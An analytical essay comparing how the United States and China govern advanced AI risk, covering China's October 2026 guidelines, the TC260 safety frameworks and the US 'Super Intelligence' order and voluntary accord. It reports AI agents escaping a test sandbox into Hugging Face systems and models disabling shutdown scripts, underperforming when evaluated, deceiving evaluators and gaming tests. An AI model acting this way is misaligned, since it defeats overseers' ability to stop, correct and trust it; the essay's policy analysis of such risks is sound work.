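# How the United States and China govern the risks of advanced AI after China's October 2026 guidelines

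## What China issued in October 2026, and how it came to be contrasted with the United States

The United States and China are home to nearly all the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and their governments manage its dangers differently. On 9 October 2026, the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party, the Party's senior governing body, and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued economic guidelines that include a call to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Three days later, Voice of America, which the US government funds to reach audiences abroad, published an explainer contrasting state direction in China with self-governance in the United States, meaning safety rules that companies set and enforce themselves, with no legal penalty for breaking them.

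Other writers had already drawn much the same contrast, and there is a good deal of truth in it. But the October guidelines are an odd document to base it on.

### The text of the October guidelines

The guidelines' full title is the Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces. The last four words are President Xi Jinping's name for growth that comes from new technology and higher productivity rather than from ever more labour, land and capital. The full Chinese text, in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026), has a statement of aims, then 19 numbered measures, then a part on implementation. The measures fall under five areas: scientific innovation, its integration with industry, the pattern of development (mostly energy and the environment), institutional reform, and talent. Very little of the text concerns AI, which appears by name in three of the 19 measures. The measures also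 cover grain yields, shipbuilding, carbon markets, venture capital and the pay of university researchers.

Measure 5 has one line on using AI to change how scientists work. Most of the AI policy is in measure 10, under a heading that calls for full implementation of AI Plus (人工智能+), the national programme that Beijing launched in August 2025 to spread AI through industry, services and government. Of the four sentences under that heading, only the last concerns safety. In the first, the leadership asks for AI to remake traditional industries and for faster adoption in cars, phones, computers and humanoid robots. The second covers breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology, and a better supply of computing power, algorithms and data. The third covers national bases where industries can try out AI, and promoting its use in every sector.

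Under that 28-character sentence, officials are to build a system of "technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response" and to "ensure that artificial intelligence is safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). The three parts of the system form a sequence in which people watch for signs of trouble, issue a warning when those signs add up to a risk, and respond once harm has begun or is close. Chinese officials also use this vocabulary for floods and epidemics.

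Beyond that, the sentence is unclear. The Chinese for technical monitoring (技术监测) can mean monitoring the technology or monitoring by technical means. The target might be a model in a laboratory, a chatbot in public use or a robot on a factory floor. The sentence has no grammatical subject, which is normal in Chinese policy prose, so it doesn't specify who builds the system. It also gives no date or budget.

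Of the three adjectives, 安全 covers both safety (no accidents) and security (no attacks or subversion), for which English has separate words. 可控 ("controllable") is the policy term for AI that stays under human direction and, in practice, under the state's direction as well. A chatbot that does exactly what each user asks, for example, is controllable in an engineer's sense but may be quite uncontrollable in a regulator's.

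Measure 15, on market regulation, adds a phrase about strengthening governance "in fields such as artificial intelligence and biology". The phrase appears between a line about monopolies and unfair competition and a line about joint supervision by several departments, with fewer on-site inspections. Nothing specifies what the stronger governance would consist of.

The sharpest warnings in the guidelines are about money. In the closing part, the leadership tells officials not to drift from the real economy into the virtual one, chase size for its own sake or inflate bubbles. It forbids them to misuse policy in the name of new quality productive forces, and it promises to hold to account anyone who causes heavy losses by rushing into blind investment. An official who carried out measure 10 too eagerly would face a greater risk of punishment under the guidelines than a company whose model did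 something dangerous.

The official summary, Xinhua's *中共中央、国务院印发《关于发展新质生产力的意见》* (2026), came out eight minutes after the full text. It repeats the warnings about bubbles almost word for word but omits the AI safety sentence. I wouldn't read much into the omission, because the summary reduces every measure to its heading and the safety sentence comes at the end of measure 10.

The wording of measure 7 gives slight support to the same reading. The leadership wants drones and commercial spaceflight to grow "on the premise of ensuring safety", which puts safety first as a condition for growth, while measure 10 lists safety last, as one task among several. This difference may only be a drafting habit.

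### What force Opinions have

Opinions (意见) are a type of Chinese policy document that directs officials and signals priorities. They are not statutes, which the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass, so a company cannot break an Opinion as it can break a law. The closing part of Xinhua's text is addressed to all regions and relevant departments, under the unified leadership of the Party centre, and the careers of officials at all levels depend on how they respond. Ministries and provinces turn such documents into plans, budgets and sometimes binding rules. A developer would come under a new obligation only when binding rules were issued.

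The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and the office of the Party's Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission are responsible for coordinating the work. They handle strategy and disputes between regions and departments, track results, and refer major matters upward. Both are economic bodies, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, is not mentioned.

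The full text also does not mention superintelligence, AI models of any kind (including frontier models), or AI escaping human control. It places no AI safety duty on developers. It does not mention testing a model before release, registering it or reporting an accident, and it sets no penalty for a company that releases a dangerous model. China does have rules of that sort in other instruments, which predate October, so these gaps are poor evidence that it regulates AI lightly. But they do show that the October guidelines are not a new regime for frontier AI companies.

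### The Voice of America explainer

The explainer appeared on Voice of America's Chinese-language site, with the date 12 October in its web address. China Money Network published an English reprint, *Divergent Paths* (2026), on 13 October. *Divergent Paths* opens by saying that both countries are responding to risks from "increasingly powerful super-intelligence systems, commonly known as artificial intelligence or AI". It then says their strategies reflect "starkly different political systems and strategic priorities".

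The explainer then describes the guidelines, starting with the system for monitoring, warning and response. It goes on to say that the document "also" aims to spread AI through industry and push for key technologies. These statements are accurate, but the emphasis is the reverse of that in the Chinese text, where the first three of the four sentences in measure 10 are about promoting AI and the last is about safety. A reader who learned of the guidelines through the explainer would reasonably take them for a document about AI risk.

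A commentary in Caixin Global (2026) drew the contrast in August, before Voice of America did. It compared voluntary cooperation between Washington and frontier developers with the filing, licensing and approval before release that China requires. It also noted that California and New York had passed binding safety laws of their own, so the United States was not without rules. Business Report's *US and China diverge on how best to manage AI's growing risks*, summarising a New York Times article, contrasted anxiety in the United States after AI systems hacked computer networks with a general view in China that AI is manageable and worth the risk.

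A third version came from Singapore in September, when Lianhe Zaobao's *既要防失控又不愿落后 中美AI安全治理各走各路？* (2026) compared AI to a car. According to the article, some American technology leaders feared that the car would go out of control at speed and wanted the whole field to slow down, while China preferred to fit good brakes and drive faster.

These versions differ on which country is more cautious. China looks stricter on legal obligations, but it is pressing ahead with development while the people calling for restraint are American company executives. The US government is not among them. President Trump publicly opposed slowing down on 14 September, according to *综述丨AI发展须降速？* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua survey of the American debate. "The American approach" can therefore mean White House policy, the laws of particular states or the opinions of a few chief executives, and the contrast with China depends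 on which is meant.

### Why the explainer speaks of "super-intelligence"

The odd phrase in the explainer's first sentence probably came from Washington. On 22 September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would "officially" rename AI, saying the existing name made the technology seem fake. In an online poll that followed, 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

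On 29 September, Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The White House presented a voluntary accord with AI companies the same day, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The order changes terminology without changing the law. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, executive departments and agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Statutes keep the old terms, and nobody has to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The order uses federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which on a plain reading includes spam filters, since it covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real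 or virtual environments" in pursuit of goals that people set.

Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to submit proposed legislative language. Kratsios was to cover a federal definition of "Super Intelligence", possible changes to the statutes that refer to AI, and any further executive action. The deadline was 28 November, and no proposal appears to have been made public by early December. A draft may exist, since the order called for submission, not publication. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the borrowed definition as the one in the order.

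Giella found that officials had mostly complied, but inconsistently. A State Department web page introduced Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, as the department's flagship effort on "Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. Outside the executive branch, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, openly refused and ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would keep "SI" for models at or near real superintelligence.

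This is probably why Voice of America wrote "super-intelligence", but the link is an inference. Lee (2026), in *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'*, reported that an email told State Department staff dealing with the United Nations to change the wording in all their documents. A cable in October extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles across the department, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*. No equivalent instruction to Voice of America has come to light, and it is debatable whether a broadcaster's news copy counts as an agency's public communication.

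The evidence for the link is the timing, the federal funding and the phrase itself. Adding that people commonly call "super-intelligence" AI makes sense only if the two names refer to the same thing, as they do in the order but not in technical usage. The original's web address also contains "AI regulation". However, the English wording comes from a reprint of an article on a Chinese-language site, so a translator may have influenced it.

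### Frontier AI, superintelligence and loss of control

The renaming matters here because "superintelligence" already had a meaning, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* the week of Trump's speech. In technical use, it is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, meant this when he described a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" and doubted that humanity could keep control of it. The order's term also covers the spam filter, which is far from superintelligence in Wang's sense. Below, "Super Intelligence", with capitals and quotation marks, always refers to the US government's name for all AI.

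Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out at the start of September 2026. The firms that build these models are called frontier developers. A frontier model can be ordinary a year later. Most of the dispute about safety rules concerns this small group of models and companies, whereas measure 10 of the October guidelines is about AI in general, including AI in phones and cars.

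Loss of control (失控) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The closest real events occurred in the summer of 2026. *防范AI"失控"，中美如何合作* (郑, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a security test at OpenAI involving AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents exploited flaws in their closed test environment, got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and read some of its private data. This was a small-scale loss of control, over where the agents went and what they accessed. In a full loss of control, the operators would also be unable to shut the system down after it broke out.

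郑 asks readers to distinguish between what has already happened, how likely it is to happen again outside a test, and what governments should do about it. Agents did break out, but this does not establish that AI in general is out of control, or by itself justify a halt to research. The commentary also points to version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which directly addresses models that seize resources without permission, evade safeguards, deceive their evaluators or break out of isolation. Chinese policymakers have therefore written about loss of control in some detail, though not in the October guidelines.

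### Four tests of the contrast

Whether the contrast holds up depends on four questions that the October guidelines do not settle. The first is what a frontier developer in each country has to do even if it would rather not. The answer depends on how rules are enforced as well as how they are worded, because a filing rule that officials apply loosely could constrain a company less than a promise it would not dare break publicly.

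Measure 10 calls for warning and emergency response when a model misbehaves, and American companies promise controls of their own. The incidents of 2026 show who found out, who had to be told and who could order a company to stop.

Voice of America's writer attributed the difference to both political systems and strategic priorities, but these explanations lead to different predictions. If political systems are the cause, the two approaches should remain different however the technology changes, whereas if strategic priorities are the cause, either government could change its approach when its interests change.

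Rivalry between the United States and China does not necessarily rule out common limits on AI. Each government can point to the other as a reason not to slow down, but both have reason to fear a system that nobody can stop. An agreement also would not require them to govern their own companies in the same way.

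## The Chinese case for control by the state

Beijing's case for supervising AI starts from the view that AI is powerful but people can govern it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) contrasts this view with the American debate, which centres on whether frontier AI could threaten humanity. Chinese officials have made the rest of the argument across speeches, a statute and technical guidance, which together make a better case than the slogans suggest.

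### The argument at its strongest

In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) said that AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity". He had already placed AI in a line of technologies with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. That comparison lends some support to the case for state control, since governments learned to regulate boilers and power lines while both were still spreading. Later in the speech he called AI a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability". The premise is roughly that people can control AI as they have long controlled horses, which are stronger than their riders and sometimes bolt.

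Chinese law reflects the same view. A single sentence in Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, building up computing power, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. Zou Xuegeng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the reasoning in the Party newspaper Guangming Daily (translated in Cowhig 2026, *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*). On Zou's reading, the law builds security into the whole process of development, rather than treating AI as only a risk to contain or as a privileged field outside regulation.

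That leads to the second premise, that development and security have to advance together because each depends on the other. In a commentary on Xi's speech, Xinhua described speed and stability as supporting each other and denied that keeping AI controllable means putting it in shackles. The premise is plausible, since unsafe products would put off the hospitals and factories that Beijing wants to adopt AI, and a country with weak AI will struggle to defend itself against people with strong AI.

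Some evidence supports the second reason. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's escaped agents in July, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. The article also cites experts who worry that people can alter and redistribute such models with little oversight, which means the models could help attackers as well as defenders.

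The second premise doesn't settle which goal takes priority when the two conflict. The most recent official guidance on AI risk is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, which drafts these frameworks under the guidance of the CAC. The framework calls innovation the "first priority" of AI governance and the prevention of risk its "starting point and end point", without ranking one above the other. It comes closer to ranking them in its first principle, under which officials should leave new technology room for error but act promptly against risks to the public, national security or human survival.

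The third premise is that someone outside the company needs to monitor its AI. A company can monitor its own model, but it sees little of what happens when the model interacts with other companies' agents or when criminals use it to attack a power grid. TC260 also criticizes both ways of releasing a model. With a closed model, the vendor alone designs the safety mechanisms, by rules that outsiders can't easily inspect or verify. With an open one, users can weaken or remove the safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. And if an AI system started to cause damage across several industries at once, only a government could order banks, hospitals and network operators to act together.

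Chinese officials don't quite say that the state alone can see the whole system and respond to an emergency, which is the strongest form of the premise. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the website of China National Radio, describes a division of labour in which the government supervises and companies carry the main responsibility, with roles for industry self-discipline, public oversight and international cooperation. The Chinese model therefore includes a good deal of self-governance, and it differs from the American model, if at all, in that an official can check the company's work.

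If all this is right, the sensible response to risk is to supervise AI while companies develop it. TC260's drafters call this 随行伴跑, or "running alongside". Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies that helped to write version 3.0, told state media that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should then re-examine a sample. The tests are supposed to change as the technology does, and companies should build safety requirements into every stage of a product's life, from design to withdrawal. This scheme leaves little room for pausing development, because supervisors learn what to look for by watching it.

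The weak point is the first premise, on which the rest of the case depends. Supervising AI as it develops works if problems appear gradually, supervisors can see them, and there is time to correct them. TC260's drafters are less sure of this than the talk of trusted tools suggests. They write in their preface that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself, as models optimise their own learning and improve themselves recursively (each version helping to build a better one). They call for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the technology will outrun human foresight and control. If they do, supervisors will be unable to keep up. American executives who want a slowdown have much the same worry, and differ from the drafters mainly over what to do before anyone knows whether this will happen.

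### How loss of control entered the official documents

The first version of the framework, released in September 2024, said it could not be ruled out that a future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times. Obtaining resources and self-copying matter more than self-awareness, which the scenario doesn't need. A system with its own computing power no longer relies on the operator's, and a system with copies elsewhere survives when the operator switches one off. Any conflict with its operators would then be hard to end. But saying that this could not be ruled out is a weak claim, which implies no particular probability or date.

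The committee revised the scenario in September 2025. In Version 2.0, AI first makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and only then acquires resources, replicates itself and seeks power. The change matters because regulators can get a fair idea of the next model from the current one if AI improves smoothly, but after a leap, even last month's tests may be of little use. A sudden leap is therefore close to the worst case for a policy of regulating AI alongside its development, yet the committee kept that policy when it added the leap to its scenario.

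Version 2.0 also added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert interpretation later published on the CAC's website, which mentioned a possible "AI breaking loose", the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development. Chinese regulators were thus referring to human survival about ten months before Xi's speech in Shanghai.

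Version 3.0 describes some of this as a current risk. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced the new framework on 14 September, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. The framework's list of flaws in AI models themselves now includes unexpected behaviour, which covers models that hide their abilities, seize resources or deceive evaluators.

A box beside this entry gives examples. Some models reportedly kept working on a task after users told them to shut down, by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or disguised what they had done, to get a better result. Models also exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, escaped isolation and got into real external systems. The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety tests harder to trust.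 They credit the cases to "industry reports" and name no model or company, so the box is not evidence that Chinese regulators observed any of this behaviour themselves.

The framework sorts risks into three groups: flaws in the technology, dangers in its use, and wider effects on society. Loss of control appears in all three. The first group includes AI that refuses to shut down. The second includes agents that start a cyberattack on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task, and robots that go out of control and set off a chain of accidents. The third includes AI that escapes human control altogether. A separate appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up about nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text. The framework shows sustained technical attention to these risks, but it creates no legal duties, because a standards committee cannot legislate and the preface gives the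 aim as consensus on good practice.

### Where the October sentence came from

On 25 April 2025, Xi chaired a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In it, Xi says that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. He calls for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure "the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI".

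In the Chinese text that Xinhua published, the safety sentence in the October 2026 guidelines exactly copies that passage from Xi's remarks eighteen months earlier. The guidelines' line about AI leading a change in how scientists work also begins with a phrase from the April session.

Some of the vocabulary goes back at least to October 2023, when China's Global AI Governance Initiative called for constant improvement in the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI. The list no longer includes fairness, though Xi mentioned it elsewhere in the April session.

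Four months after that session, the formula, or something close to it, entered government policy. On 26 August 2025 the State Council published *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which launched AI Plus. A summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists early warning systems and emergency response for AI risks among the document's contents.

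In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi changed the wording. He put "laws and regulations" first in the list, before monitoring, warning and response, and gave the purpose as keeping AI "always under human control". Within two months, TC260 had adopted the new version as the text of its principle on preventing loss of control. It also borrowed from the speech in its preface, which opens with a long string of Xi's phrases and promises to seek answers to the four questions he had put to the conference, the first being how people should get along with thinking machines.

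The October guidelines went back to the older version. Their sentence on safety mentions neither laws nor human control. The drafters copied a passage from April 2025 but also left out the demand immediately before it for faster work on laws, application norms and ethical rules. The evidence that these omissions mark a retreat is thin. When Xi spoke of human control in July, he was saying what all countries should do. Later in the speech, when he turned to China's own policy, he used "safe, secure and controllable", much as the guidelines do. Work on legislation has also continued. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was accelerating research into a broader AI law.

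So the October 2026 sentence had no new content, but it carried more authority. A news agency had reported the same words in April 2025 in its summary of a leader's remarks, and they now appeared in a joint document of the Central Committee and the State Council, which officials have to act on. Chinese officials learn from this kind of repetition that a leader's phrase has become a task. It is weak evidence that anything AI did in the summer of 2026 newly alarmed Beijing.

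### What the security minister counts as a danger

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published the most detailed recent statement of AI's risks by a senior official. His article appeared on 13 September 2026 in a magazine that the CAC publishes. Chen runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, and he writes from that perspective.

Chen begins with political risks. More than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June, and he worries that hostile forces can now use faked video and automated accounts to produce political rumours and harmful information cheaply and in bulk. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes him calling this "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security".

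Chen's second risk is cyberattacks, and he names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. In the Chinese text he presents them as signs of a new stage, in which finding software flaws becomes an industrial process and AI fights AI. He writes that some countries and organisations can already find flaws in bulk, link them into a route of attack and complete complex intrusions, which puts China's critical infrastructure in serious danger. His concern had some basis in September 2026, since American developers and testers had been describing their models' hacking abilities in similar terms.

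The third danger is espionage, including Chinese users who feed sensitive material into foreign chatbots. The fourth is that countries with an advantage in chips and models use "national security" to keep others from catching up, which describes American policy without naming it. The fifth covers opaque algorithms, poisoned data, the difficulty of assigning responsibility for automated decisions, and laws that lag behind the technology. The last is the use of AI in war.

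None of the six headings covers loss of control. The gap is striking in a document from the security side of the Chinese state, because a framework written the same week has a box on models that disable their own shutdown scripts. Chen's job explains part of the omission, since a minister whose agency hunts spies will mostly focus on what people, especially foreigners, do with AI.

His remedies follow the official formula. He wants a supervision platform for AI security to monitor risks and give early warning, closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews and faster progress on specific laws. He also wants more research on chips and basic software, which is a safety measure only if dependence on foreign technology is itself a safety risk.

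Chen's second danger weakens the argument that the state can watch the whole system. Beijing cannot send inspectors into Anthropic or OpenAI, so its proposed platform could detect an attack by one of their models only when it arrived. The case for state supervision is good inside China but much weaker abroad, where, by Chen's own account, some of the most dangerous models are. He would presumably answer that this is why China needs strong models of its own and why Xi wants common international rules. But needing strong models is a reason to race, and common rules would require the cooperation of the United States, which Chen accuses of hoarding the technology.

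### Three things that "controllable" can mean

Official documents use 可控 without saying who controls what. In practice the word does at least three jobs.

Control can mean that people control the AI. The clearest example is the shutdown script in TC260's box, which tests whether the model stops when a user tells it to. The box refers to "operational controllability" and to whether people can interrupt the model, which is close to what an engineer in California would mean by control. The CAC's May 2026 guidelines on agents use the same sense of control, since they leave users with the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

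It can also mean that censors control the content. Version 3.0 lists "illegal information" among the outputs a model may produce if attackers bypass its guardrails or developers train it on unsuitable data. In China, illegal information includes political speech that would be lawful in most democracies, and Chen's complaint about rumours shows the kind of content that concerns security officials. Xi devoted another Politburo session, in November 2025, to control of the internet. CSET, which translated Xinhua's summary, *At the 23rd Collective Study Session*, commented that he seemed to regard AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control online. If so, censors have their own reason to want AI to spread.

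And it can mean that the Party controls the companies. When regulators re-examine a company's safety assessment, they decide whether the company's judgement stands. The regulator is a Party body as well as a state one. Xinhua's notice on version 3.0 credits a data and technology centre belonging to the CAC, which is the regulator's state name. A CCTV News report, republished by 央广网, quotes Wang Zhiwei, a division chief at the same centre, and places the centre under 中央网信办, the office of the Party's cyberspace commission. The CAC and this office are the same institution, so a developer that disagrees with the regulator about acceptable risk is also disagreeing with the Party.

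At the April 2025 session Xi also asked for AI chips and software that are 自主可控, or "autonomously controllable", a related phrase that causes further confusion. It means that China can make and run them without foreign suppliers, and doesn't refer to whether a model obeys its users. TC260 similarly treats the risk that a foreign government cuts off chips or software as an AI safety risk.

The first two meanings share some technology. Guardrails that stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon can also stop it from discussing a banned subject, and the same technique may bypass both restrictions. But in the cases that matter most for loss of control, a model can satisfy one meaning without satisfying the other. It might refuse every forbidden political question and still disable its own shutdown script. Its developer might obey the CAC fully and not know that this could happen.

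### Whether political control crowds out technical safety

Critics of the Chinese approach can use that last example to argue that effort would drift from technical safety towards content, even if nobody decided to neglect safety. Regulators and company compliance teams have limited time, and they will spend it where failure is visible and punishment is certain. If a chatbot insults the leadership, someone will share a screenshot within minutes, but a model that hides its abilities during a test will at first just appear to have done well.

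Monitoring and early warning also depend on people lower down reporting bad news, and officials in a strict hierarchy have reasons to withhold it. In *Preventing AI Doomsday?*, Cowhig (2026) refers to China's "control freak" model of governance and its "institutional stovepiping", in which each agency passes information up its own chain and shares little of it with other agencies. He contrasts this with the "institutionalized chaos" of the United States. These are a translator's passing remarks, not research findings, but the mechanism is plausible and bears directly on the premise that the state can see the whole system.

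Better evidence comes from Wang, the division chief at the CAC, who told state media that China urgently needed to fill gaps in routine professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safety guardrails. He said China also needed to strengthen the rules and technical tools for coordinating AI governance across fields such as data security and personal information. This is an official admission that technical testing lags, two years after the first framework. Wang's remarks are consistent with the objection but do not prove it. He did not blame censorship for the lag, and a country without censorship could have the same gaps because the tests are hard to build.

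The reply is that Chinese documents have treated loss of control as a risk in its own right since 2024, and the drafters have made it more specific over three versions. Version 3.0 lists illegal output and refusal to shut down separately, with different causes. A paragraph about models that deliberately underperform when they notice a test is of no use for censorship. The drafters included it because they, or the specialists they consulted, think the problem is real.

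Defenders could add that content control has given Chinese regulators access to companies and practice in examining their systems, and that they could use both to regulate other risks. I find this only partly convincing. A censor can check a chatbot's answers against a list of forbidden subjects, and the chatbot has no incentive to answer differently for the censor. But no such list can identify a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. Identifying one takes researchers who can study what happens inside the model, and regulators can have access to companies without having those researchers.

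The reply refutes the cruder version of the objection, that "controllable" is just a polite word for censored, but not the more careful one. A risk can have its own heading in a framework and still get a small share of the staff and money. How regulators divide their inspections between forbidden content and models that resist shutdown would be better evidence of their priorities than another version of the framework.

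## The American case for leaving safety to the companies

In China a regulator is supposed to re-check a sample of what companies report about their own models. The Trump administration thinks officials would do that job badly and that the attempt would seriously harm the country. Nobody in Washington has laid out the whole argument in one place. Its parts are spread across executive orders, a strategy document and remarks by the president, the vice-president and the Speaker of the House, and they are more persuasive together.

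### Why Washington would rather not regulate first

The first argument is that developers understand their models better than outside inspectors do. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," Trump told reporters on 29 September 2026, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A developer has the training data, unpublished test results and the people who built the model. An inspector has to know what to ask for and then request it. Models also pick up abilities that nobody planned, and the staff who work with them all day will usually notice first.

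Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the same day that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles and proposed laws in a December 2024 report by a House task force on AI. If Congress had enacted those proposals immediately, companies would probably now be following rules written for chatbots, while the serious trouble comes from agents.

At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. That suspicion is reasonable, because lawyers, auditors and paperwork can cost a start-up nearly as much as they cost Google, which can afford them. On the day of the accord, Vance still preferred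 working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles reported. Economic growth is also at stake. Technology firms' spending of hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure has sped up the economy and lifted the stock market, according to CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Another argument is competition with China. In a December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump described a race with adversaries and wrote that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Officials leave much of their reasoning unstated. If Chinese companies would build the strongest models even if the United States slowed down, then slowing down would leave it facing the same dangers from models it cannot inspect, made by firms that answer to the Chinese Communist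 Party. On that view, an American lead is a safety measure. China's security minister, Chen Yixin, has the same worry about American models.

People can support this approach and still believe that AI can do harm. Trump said that when people did not use frontier models for good, "we are going to nab them", and he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. The policy, then, is to leave design and testing to the developer and let existing law deal with people who do harm, which is roughly how the United States treats most software. It works much better for a criminal who misuses a model than for a well-meaning company whose agents escape from a test, because in the second case there may be nobody to arrest.

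### From Biden's order to the accord

The United States briefly required frontier developers to report to the federal government. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. The order required companies training the largest models to tell the government what they were training, how they protected it, and what they found in red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to discover what harm it could do. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to review all actions taken under it and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American dominance in AI.

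The repeal removed less than its critics sometimes suggest. Biden's order required companies to report their results but not to act on them, so a developer could disclose an alarming result and release the model anyway. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule by the time of the repeal.

The order is also a fair test of Johnson's point about timing. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. A developer who reached the same abilities with less computing power would not have had to report. But Biden had told the Commerce Department to keep the technical conditions up to date, so officials could have changed the threshold without going back to Congress or the president.

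In July 2025 the administration replaced Biden's approach with its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance and calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI policy, lists the main measures. Officials were to remove regulations, consider a state's attitude to AI when awarding funds, and review past actions by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law.

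The same plan prioritized evaluating models, assessing their risks to national security and biosecurity, and researching what happens inside them, which is called interpretability. It described the inner workings of frontier systems as still poorly understood. So the administration was willing to fund safety science and test models with the companies' cooperation, but not to tell companies what to do about the results. A legislative framework that the White House proposed in 2026 took the same approach. It would create no new regulatory bodies and would have federal law override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. Congress had not enacted it by July.

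For a few weeks that spring, the administration seemed to be changing its mind. In May, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how well AI could hack, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee tests before release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called this "a recognition that Big Tech cannot self-regulate" in a statement published in *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026). In early June, Trump signed two directives that signalled a more "custodial" stance, according to Klare (2026) in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. One of them, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covered early access to new models and the repair of software flaws.

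By the end of the summer, Aguirre's reading no longer held. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, and pressure for action grew ahead of the midterm elections on 3 November. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump responded by inviting the AI companies' chief executives to lunch.

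### What six companies signed

The lunch on 29 September produced a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump posted it on his social media site that night. He signed it with six technology executives, including the chief executives Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia, whose chips most of the others use), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, signed for their companies. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

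webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company then promises four layers of controls and audits.

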